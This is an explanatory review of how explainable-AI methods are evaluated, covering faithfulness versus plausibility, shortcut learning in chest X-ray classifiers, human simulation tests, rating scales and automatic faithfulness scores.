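# Evaluating AI explanations: whether people understand them, decide better with them, and can read a prediction's reliability from them

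## What makes an explanation good, and what makes a model reliable?

Many AI systems give a reason along with their output. A program that classifies chest X-rays may highlight the part of the image that most influenced its answer, and a chatbot may add a paragraph justifying its diagnosis. Researchers call the study of such reasons explainable AI, and they use "explanation" for anything a system shows a person to account for a model's output. A model's accuracy doesn't measure how good its explanations are, so they need separate tests.

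In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a system doesn't need explanations if its mistakes do little harm or long use has already shown that it works. They give postal code sorting as an example. They argue that people do need explanations when nobody can fully specify the problem. For example, an engineer can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender can't specify in advance every form that discrimination might take.

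### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. If a model labels the review "I like this movie" as positive, the word "like" might receive the highest score. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heat map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to compute the scores. Some methods mask part of the input and measure how much the output changes, while others calculate how steeply the output responds to tiny changes in that part. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. Shapley methods average how much each part contributes when it is added to different combinations of the other parts.

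Other explanations point to evidence. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system asked for the size of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The system answers 900,000 km² and picks out two sentences, one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one that gives the Kalahari's area. An explanation by similar examples shows past cases, such as three older X-rays that resemble a new one, with their diagnoses.

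A counterfactual is a changed input that would have produced a different output, such as "if the applicant had earned 5,000 more a year, the bank would have approved the loan". Counterfactuals can also be made for images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a second network to redraw X-rays so that a COVID-19 classifier's prediction reversed, then examined what had changed in the images.

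A written rationale gives the reason in prose, such as "the man leans over a pickup truck, which implies that he is touching it." A rationale that a language model writes for its own answer is called a self-explanation. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer, such as the intermediate sums in an arithmetic problem. Because the trace comes first, it can shape the answer, though Sun notes that a coherent trace may still justify an answer that other factors determined.

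### A marker in the corner of an X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because these rates differ so much, a model can predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising where an image was taken. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital system was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where radiology technicians place a metal token before taking the X-ray.

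Those heat maps came from the network that predicted the hospital, so they do not prove that the pneumonia classifier depended on the token. DeGrave and colleagues ran a more direct test on their COVID-19 classifier. Its heat maps frequently highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative image collections. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Both effects were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

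Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output (some papers call it fidelity or correctness). If a pneumonia classifier depends on the metal token, a faithful heat map marks the token, and any radiologist can tell that a piece of metal is not a sign of pneumonia. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. A map that coloured the lungs instead would look sensible to the same radiologist but would hide the classifier's reliance on the token.

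Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Schuff and colleagues similarly argue that if the system behind an explanation is replaced with one that works differently, the same explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

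Evidence of faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model, such as the marker swap. Researchers can also plant a fault, so that they know the right explanation beforehand. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers stamped the text "CXR-ROOM1" on training X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and the resulting model's explanation for that condition clearly showed the text. However, a heat map covers only one image. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, a person who sees heat maps highlight a hospital's watermark on a few X-rays will conclude that the model responds to the watermark wherever it appears, and that general claim needs its own check.

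Even a map that shows the marker can mislead. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an image model's 144 attention heads, which weight some parts of an image over others. One head gave more weight to the top-left corner, where the annotation text sits, than to the lungs in 62% of 200 X-rays. They then switched off this head in a diagnostic classifier. The predicted label changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had given more weight to the corner and in 5.2% of the others, so switching it off had no effect specific to the text. When they switched off three such heads at once, the labels changed in 9.8% and 11.7% of the images, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the information also travels through other heads. However, the same numbers would appear if the diagnosis did not depend on the text at all, and these experiments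 do not seem to settle which is true. A better test would be to erase the text from the image and measure whether the diagnosis changes.

An explanation is sound if what it states about the world is true and its steps follow. Soundness applies most naturally to explanations in words. Suppose the classifier's answer comes with the sentence "the lower right lung is clouded, which suggests pneumonia". If the lung is clouded, the sentence is sound, but it is still unfaithful if the token produced the answer. Conversely, "This token comes from a hospital where a third of the X-rays show pneumonia, so this patient has pneumonia" would describe the model faithfully but would be a bad argument. For reasoning traces, Sun reports that human checkers look at whether each step is correct and whether the steps together suffice for the answer.

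An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input or the fitted model changes slightly, or when the random seed changes. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the demand for stability to the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too. One test adds a constant to the whole input, which leaves the output unchanged, and checks whether the heat map changes. If the highlighted area shifts from the token to the left lung, at least one of the two maps is suspect.

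Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because a map that colours both lungs on every X-ray stays the same whatever the model relied on. Differences between explanations are also harder to interpret when the seed changes than when the input changes, because two networks trained from different seeds may depend on different features, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

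### The parts of reliability

Reliability is how far one can depend on a prediction. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022), which compares fifteen earlier surveys, uses the word more narrowly. It groups reliability and robustness into one criterion, which is how much small changes to the input affect the prediction. The broader sense also includes accuracy and calibration.

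Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. For classifiers that output a score, researchers often also report the AUROC. For pneumonia, this is the chance that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861.

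Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. In symbols, a calibrated model satisfies

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

for every value of c. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration and ranking can come apart: halve every predicted probability of pneumonia and the AUROC stays the same, while the probabilities become useless as probabilities. Zech and colleagues plotted observed against predicted rates of pneumonia, where a slope of 1 is what one wants. A model from Mount Sinai had a slope of 0.047 at the NIH, and a model from the NIH had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a related split, in which rankings held up at new hospitals and decision thresholds did not.

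Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions change. At the third hospital system, in Indiana, the pooled classifier's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815, though the Indiana figure has a wide margin of error because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates at the two original hospitals. When the rates were equal, the classifier's AUROC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the AUROC at the original hospitals to 0.899 but lowered it in Indiana to 0.641. Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut, since DeGrave and colleagues found that some, such as how technicians position the patient, carry over from one collection to another.

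### Why explanation quality and reliability come apart

Faithfulness concerns the link between explanation and model, and correctness the link between answer and world. All four combinations are possible.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | The classifier responds to a clouded lung, the map marks the clouding, and the patient has pneumonia. | The classifier responds to the token, the map marks the token, and the patient is healthy. |
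| **Unfaithful explanation** | The classifier responds to the token, the map colours the lungs, and the patient has pneumonia. | The classifier responds to the token, the map colours the lungs, and the patient is healthy. |

An explanation method succeeds when it faithfully explains a wrong answer, and the explanation is often valuable because it gives the radiologist grounds to reject that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. A faithful explanation of a correct answer, the top left cell, can still reveal a bad reason. At Mount Sinai, where pneumonia is common, a classifier that responds to the token will often be right, and a faithful map will then mark the token beside a correct diagnosis.

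Right answers with unfaithful explanations are easy to overlook, because nothing has gone wrong yet. *MIRAGE* (2026) shows how readily models can answer correctly without the evidence a reader would assume they used. It tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on image questions, some of them about radiology, with the images withheld. For every model on all six benchmarks, accuracy without the images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. If a model that has not been given the image describes a shadow on the lung, its answer may be correct, but the description cannot be the reason for it. An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when the answer is wrong, because it gives a doctor a persuasive reason to accept a mistake.

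An explanation can help a person tell right answers from wrong ones even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented text system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the model works, but users would still do better with them, because they look more sensible when the model is right. How often each case in the table occurs in practice has to be measured.

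### Who needs explanations, and how to test them

Developers use explanations to find faults such as the token and repair them before release. Expert users, such as radiologists, must decide whether to accept the system's answer. The people affected, here the patients, may want to know why they received a diagnosis and whether they have grounds to question it. Outside auditors check whether a system meets a legal or professional standard. The same explanation can suit one group and fail another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that even plausibility depends on the rater's expertise.

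Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, radiologists diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help. This level gives the strongest evidence but takes a lot of experts' time.

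Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong, so the test measures understanding of the model separately from the model's accuracy.

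Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, on the theory that shorter explanations are easier to follow. It is inexpensive and repeatable, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being used. Löfström and colleagues found no agreed pass mark for any of the criteria in the fifteen surveys they reviewed, so such a score can rank two methods without showing that either is good enough.

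Researchers rarely test explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, used keywords to search 18,254 papers on explainability and found that 128 (0.7%) included a human study of some form. The search may have missed studies described in other words, but it would have to have missed a great many for human studies to be common. Most claims that a method makes models understandable therefore rest on formulas or on the researchers' own impressions.

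Researchers still need experiments to find out whether explanations help people understand a model and make better decisions with it, and whether people can use explanations to judge when to rely on the model.

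## How can one test whether a person understands a model?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Most tests of understanding therefore hide the model's output and ask a person to predict it, a task researchers call simulating the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do with an altered version of that input.

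### Forward simulation

A forward test begins with training. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B, with a heat map over the part of each curve that decided the class. In 20 training trials, people guessed the class and then learned the AI's answer. They then guessed without feedback in 20 test trials, and their score was the share of guesses that matched the AI's.

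The explanation must not reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, so a person who reads "92% positive" beside a film review can copy the answer without understanding the model. One can remove whatever reveals the output. The heat maps in the curve experiment marked the decisive stretch, but people still had to look at the curve to see whether it held a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, showed people the weights or the decision tree that explained a model, but hid the resulting prediction.

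As a stricter remedy, Hase and Bansal explained only the training examples and tested people on new inputs without explanations, so people could improve only by learning something about the model in general. This version also depends on memory, and some participants reported struggling to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples.

People also need to take the test without explanations, either in a separate control group or before they see any. Many people can predict a model fairly well from general knowledge, since anyone can tell a glowing film review from a scathing one. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which people who saw counterfactual explanations averaged about 81% on the task. That study had no control group, so nobody knows whether they would have reached 81% anyway. With a control group, a researcher can calculate the simulatability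 gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The test items need balancing too. If a model labels 90% of X-rays as healthy, a person who always answers "healthy" scores 90%. Using equal numbers of each output brings that score down to 50%. People can also score well without understanding the model if it is usually right and they know the correct answers. The film-review classifier in Hase and Bansal's experiment was right about 81% of the time, so a perfect judge of reviews who knew nothing about the classifier would have matched it on about 81% of them. Hase and Bansal therefore chose reviews so that half of the positive outputs and half of the negative outputs were wrong, which would bring that person's score down to 50%. Because the model errs on half of these test items, the score doesn't measure how often people would predict it correctly in ordinary use.

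Another way to keep out prior knowledge is to hide what the labels mean. In a preliminary study with 24 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues called mushrooms "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of poisonous and edible.

### Counterfactual simulation

In Hase and Bansal's version, a person sees a film review, its true label and the model's output, then predicts the model's output for an edited copy of the review. After 16 or 32 such items, the person repeats them with an explanation of each original output.

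One review called a film "bittersweet". The edited version replaced this word with "teary" and changed two others, which switched the model's output from positive to negative. One of the explanations attributed the original output to "bittersweet" alone, so people could not tell from it what the model would output without that word. People who saw various kinds of explanation predicted the switch in 7 of 13 answers.

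In a counterfactual test, people already know the model's original output, so an explanation of that output reveals less about the answer than it would in a forward test. The explanation can still reveal the answer if it consists of altered inputs and one of them nearly matches the test item. If most edits leave the output unchanged, a person can also do well by always answering "no change", so Hase and Bansal chose edits that had a 50% chance of changing the output.

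Because the same people answer before and after, each person serves as their own control. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. However, people may also improve with practice, and the second round repeats the items of the first. To account for practice, a researcher could have a separate group take both rounds without explanations and subtract that group's improvement from the improvement of the group with explanations.

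Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that people should edit the input themselves until the output changes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used this form, asking people to change one attribute as little as possible. In their main study, with 340 people, accuracy was lower on this task than in forward simulation, which they attribute to having to reason backwards from the desired output to the input. They also mention that a language model can serve as a rough substitute for the person who makes the predictions.

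### How many trials a test needs

Some people who understand nothing will score well by luck. Suppose that a person takes 20 trials with two possible answers each. For someone who guesses, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more right ones. Hence

P(15 or more right) = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

Someone who guesses on 20 questions with two possible answers each has a 0.058 probability of getting 14 or more right. At the usual 5% level, a person therefore needs at least 15 right answers before a researcher can say they did better than chance.

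Many people who have learned something about the model will still fall short of that threshold. Someone who can predict 70% of the model's outputs will get at least 15 out of 20 right only 42% of the time. Fewer such people fall short on longer tests, as the table below shows.

| Trials | Right answers needed | Chance of reaching this by guessing | Chance for someone who can predict 70% of outputs |
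|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.040 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 59 | 0.044 | 0.99 |

To judge individuals, a researcher therefore needs around 40 trials per person, and more if explanations give only a partial grasp of the model. High scores also turn up by chance when many people take the test. If 50 people guess on every trial of a 20-trial test, on average one of them will get at least 15 right, so a single high score is weak evidence that the person understands the model.

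Comparing groups takes fewer trials per person but many people. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group, with 20 test trials each, gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference half that size takes about four times as many people.

### Which explanations helped people predict a model

Hase and Bansal combined these controls in one experiment, a design that later studies followed. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

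They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed the five most important features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule under which the model very probably keeps its prediction, such as "the review contains this word".
- The prototype method used a classifier that compares each input with stored examples, and showed the most similar one.
- The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped.
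- The composite method combined the other four.

People predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 70.7% for the income data before they saw explanations. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1). Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 18.1). No other change was statistically significant. The largest average gain on the reviews was 3.8 points, from the composite.

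Even the two positive results are fairly weak. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, because they group the five methods' results once by type of data and once by type of test. If no explanation helped, one comparison in 20 would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Practice may also explain some of the gain in the counterfactual test, where accuracy rose with all five methods. In the forward test accuracy fell with three of the five, so practice can't have helped much there. The null results are also uncertain, because most of the intervals extend about 10 points on either side of the estimate. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points.

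Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the system's output for the edited input correctly. For reviews, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same, so a weak relationship could still exist. The composite explanations show the practical risk of relying on ratings, since people rated them among the best but did not clearly predict better with them.

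### Identifying what an agent is trying to do

When a model acts over many steps, a person may be able to predict its next move without knowing its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify such goals in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly.

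One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and picked the goal from the four options. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and stated their confidence in every answer. Of the last two columns below, one combines the two lowest confidence levels and the other combines the two highest, with the number of answers in brackets. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

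| Explanation | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when unconfident | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 38% (37) | 57% (271) |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 35% (88) | 37% (180) |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 33% (51) | 28% (220) |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 18% (97) | 24% (188) |

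With the videos, confident people were right more often. With the descriptions of the next action, people were confident in more than half their answers, but those answers were barely more accurate than chance. For these descriptions, it seems safer to say that confidence and accuracy were unrelated than to say, as Towers and colleagues do, that accuracy fell as confidence rose. The highest accuracy in that trend comes from only nine answers.

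People's ratings of how well they understood the explanations were also a poor guide to their accuracy. On a five-point scale, they gave the videos 3.56 and the descriptions 3.50, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, at 3.01, but had the second-highest accuracy with them.

The experiment also shows why the controls matter. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs in its forecast. They identified that goal 50.5% of the time and were close to chance on the other three. With the descriptions, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, though it was correct in only 100. Choosing "survive" too often didn't inflate the overall score, because each goal came up equally often.

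Four questions per explanation are too few to judge any one person, because someone who guesses will get at least three right about 5% of the time. With the videos, 44 of the 100 people got at least three right, which luck can't explain. With each of the other explanations, between 5 and 9 people did. Towers and colleagues write that they would ask more questions if they ran the study again. They also had no group without explanations, so the results show which explanations beat guessing and which did better than others, but not how much any of them helped compared with no explanation.

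### Asking people to explain the model

A researcher can also ask people to state the rule that the model follows. Their answers can show understanding that a prediction test misses, but some people recognise a pattern and can't put it into words. Among the people who saw fully accurate heat maps in Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, but only 12 of those 23 named the right rule. The researcher also needs to know the true rule to grade the answers, which is rarely possible with a real neural network.

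Comprehension questions check whether people can read the explanation, for example whether they know that red marks the important parts of an image in a heat map. These checks are necessary because people often interpret explanations differently than their designers intended, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports from earlier research. Towers and colleagues excluded anyone who got both opening questions wrong, but several of the remaining participants still found the task or the explanations confusing. Someone who passes may still be unable to use the heat map to predict what the model will do.

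### Rating scales

Questionnaires are the easiest method to use. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI. Such ratings don't measure whether people can predict the AI's behavior any better. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* notes that people consistently report better understanding after seeing counterfactual explanations, but that several studies that tested their understanding found no improvement.

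The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a widely used questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover, for instance, whether the explanations are detailed enough, seem complete, and help in judging when to trust the model. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, so even a perfect score would show only that users feel they understand it.

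The evidence that the scale measures this feeling well is limited. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a research meeting judge whether each statement was relevant. Answers to the different statements tended to agree, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (this statistic approaches 1 when all the statements measure the same thing). To test whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones, they asked eight volunteers to rate both. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly incorrect. Baer and colleagues still describe the scale as lacking psychometric validation.

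People can also be satisfied with an explanation that contains nothing useful. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people learn to choose the best age for claiming American Social Security benefits. After each practice problem, one group received useful explanations, another received empty ones that added no information, and a third received none. All three groups then solved ten new problems without help. The group with useful explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Yet people rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. The experiment tested whether people learned a task, which isn't quite the same as understanding a model, but it still gives good reason to doubt that satisfaction ratings measure understanding.

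Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tried to build a better questionnaire by asking about prediction directly. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. The researchers began with 60 candidate statements and narrowed them down with help from six experts and interviews with 25 people. They then tested the scale on 200 people who saw a fictional system sort coloured shapes into two classes. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, and scores differed between versions of the system that were easier or harder to predict.

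A second study, with another 200 people, used a working program that classified restaurant reviews by adding up scores for individual words. The correlation between people's ratings and the accuracy of their predictions was 0.05, practically zero. People who saw heat maps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts of the same information, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less accurately, but their ratings did not drop. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, however, so the study could have missed a modest drop in ratings.

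Schuff and colleagues found that ratings predicted accuracy in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for trust and other measures. This may help explain how ratings and accuracy are connected, but with a correlation of 0.05, the questionnaire can't replace a simulation test. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people were familiar with restaurant reviews and mistook their own judgement of the text for knowledge of the program. People had no such familiarity with the coloured shapes, which may be why the ratings tracked predictability better there.

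Ratings are still worth collecting. In their earlier paper on explanation quality, Schuff and colleagues point out that people won't use a helpful explanation if they dislike it. The 2026 paper cites a classroom study as a comparison, in which students learned more from active lessons than from lectures but felt they had learned less. A researcher who had only tested the students would have missed a reason they might resist the better method.

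Ratings are most useful alongside a simulation test, and the order of the two can change the result. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. People sometimes predict well with an explanation but rate it poorly, as they did with the reward forecasts for Ms. Pac-Man compared with the action descriptions. Such an explanation may only need a clearer presentation.

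## Do automatic quality scores predict human understanding?

A simulation test takes dozens of people, while a computer can score thousands of explanations, so researchers usually compare explanation methods with automatic scores. Most of these scores are meant to measure faithfulness, and researchers assume that people will understand a model better if its explanations score higher. That is true only if the scores track faithfulness and faithful explanations help people understand the model.

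### Scores that remove part of the input

If an explanation correctly identifies the parts of an input that drove the model's output, removing those parts should change the output. Several scores are based on this idea. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's confidence in its original answer when it receives the input x.

For a deletion curve, the computer removes one part of the input at a time, starting with the part that the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. With n parts, the deletion score is the average height of the curve:

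deletion = [s(x) + s(x without the top 1) + … + s(x without the top n)] / (n + 1)

A low deletion score is good because it means confidence fell early. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so a high average confidence is good. A related score, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), averages the drop in confidence instead of the confidence that remains, so over the same steps it ranks explanations exactly as the deletion score does.

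Comprehensiveness and sufficiency suit explanations that pick out a set of words, R, without ranking them:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's prediction depended on the words the explanation picked out. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when the score is low, which means those words alone kept the model's confidence high.

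Infidelity applies to explanations that give each part a number. The computer makes a small change to the input, uses those numbers to predict how much the confidence will change, and compares this with the actual change:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed an example with four features, which we can picture as a review of four words, A, B, C and D. The model's confidence that the review is positive, converted here to percentages, depends on which words remain, as follows.

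| Words left in the review | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A B C D | 100% |
| B C D | 40% |
| A C D | 85% |
| A B D | 90% |
| A B C | 95% |
| B C | 35% |
| C D | 30% |
| A D | 25% |
| A B | 5% |
| One word or none | 0% |

Suppose three explanations rank the words differently. One ranks them A, B, C, D. The model's confidence starts at 100%, then falls to 40%, 30%, 0% and 0% as the words are deleted in that order, for an average of 34%. Removing the top two words, A and B, leaves 30%, so comprehensiveness is 70. Keeping only those two leaves 5%, so sufficiency is 95. The next table gives the results for all three explanations. Its infidelity row is based on removing one word at a time and on the values that Shanklin and colleagues assigned to the words.

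| Score | Ranking A, B, C, D | Ranking B, C, A, D | Ranking C, D, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (low is good) | **34** | 42 | 39 |
| Insertion (high is good) | 40 | **46** | 43 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 70 | 75 | **95** |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 95 | **65** | 70 |
| Infidelity (low is good) | **0** | 637.5 | 700 |

Every explanation comes first on at least one score. The ranking that starts with A comes first on deletion and infidelity but last on the other three. Deletion and insertion rank the explanations in opposite orders. This happens because word A matters a lot when all the other words are present, but A and B are nearly worthless by themselves. Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to produce these reversals, so the example shows that they can happen, but not how often.

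Removal scores can also be wrong when any one of several features is enough to produce the model's answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) discusses a model that responds if either of two features is present. If a film review classifier outputs "positive" whenever a review contains "great" or "superb", removing "great" from a review that contains both doesn't change the output. The test would count whichever word it removed first as useless.

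Another difficulty is that software can only "remove" pixels by painting over or blurring them. The model's confidence may then fall because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, add that the choice of replacement favours some explanation methods. A method that finds important pixels by painting them grey has an advantage in a test that also paints them grey.

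One remedy is to retrain the model after each removal so that it adapts to the damaged inputs. But this changes the model that the explanation was about. If the original classifier used only "great", one retrained without "great" may do just as well with "superb", and the test would then reject a correct explanation.

### Scores that compare a heat map with a known region

Another family of scores compares the heat map with a region that should matter, such as a box that someone has drawn around the dog in a photograph. The usual formula is intersection over union:

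IoU = area in both the map and the box / area in either

If a map highlights 60 pixels, the human-drawn box contains 100, and they share 40, the intersection over union (IoU) is 40 / 120 ≈ 0.33. A stricter test, weakly supervised localisation, draws a box around the highlighted area and counts it as correct only if its IoU with the human-drawn box is above 0.5. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the human-drawn box, so a map with very little overlap can still pass.

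These scores assume that the model uses the region that people marked. If a pneumonia classifier responds to the metal token, a faithful map has an IoU of 0 with a box around the lungs, while an unfaithful map that highlights the lungs scores high. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias when people accept a map as correct because it highlights what they would have looked at themselves.

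The same mistake occurs with text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) cites researchers who compared heat maps of the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review and preferred the method whose colours matched a human reading. Unless the model uses the words as people do, the match is evidence only that the explanation looks plausible to people.

Researchers can avoid human judgement by building artificial data in which they know what determines the label. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the intended feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* points out that if the background and an object in front both match the label in every image, a model can reach perfect accuracy from the background alone. To find out which feature the model uses, researchers have to change each one separately and see whether the output changes,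 as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers.

### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require a bounding box or removing parts of the image. It replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what the model learned, and computes the heat map again. If the two maps look nearly the same, the original can't have depended on what the model learned. A companion test makes the same comparison using a model trained on randomised labels.

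Adebayo and colleagues found that some existing methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the data. They compared these methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the output "bird", even though the edge detector does not use the classifier.

*xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanations in computer vision, concludes that a method is unreliable if its map stays much the same when the model's weights are randomised. This test is useful for rejecting methods, but it can't show that one is faithful. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would give new speckle.

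### Forty-one kinds of score, and no pass mark

Researchers have proposed many more scores than these. For *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) read 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that introduced an automatic score or a variant of one. They found more than 400 scores and sorted them into 41 groups.

The largest group of scores, with 119 publications, compares an explanation with a known correct one from human annotation or artificial data. Scores based on removing features in the order an explanation gives had 75 publications, and scores based on the explanation's size had 51. The median group had 5, and eight groups had one each. These figures count publications that proposed a score, so they don't show how often researchers use it. For instance, randomising the weights is well known, but only five of the publications proposed a version of it.

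Eighteen of the 41 groups directly target faithfulness, more than target any other property. Others cover plausibility, stability or computing time. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups that researchers had applied to written explanations, though they think another 15 could be adapted.

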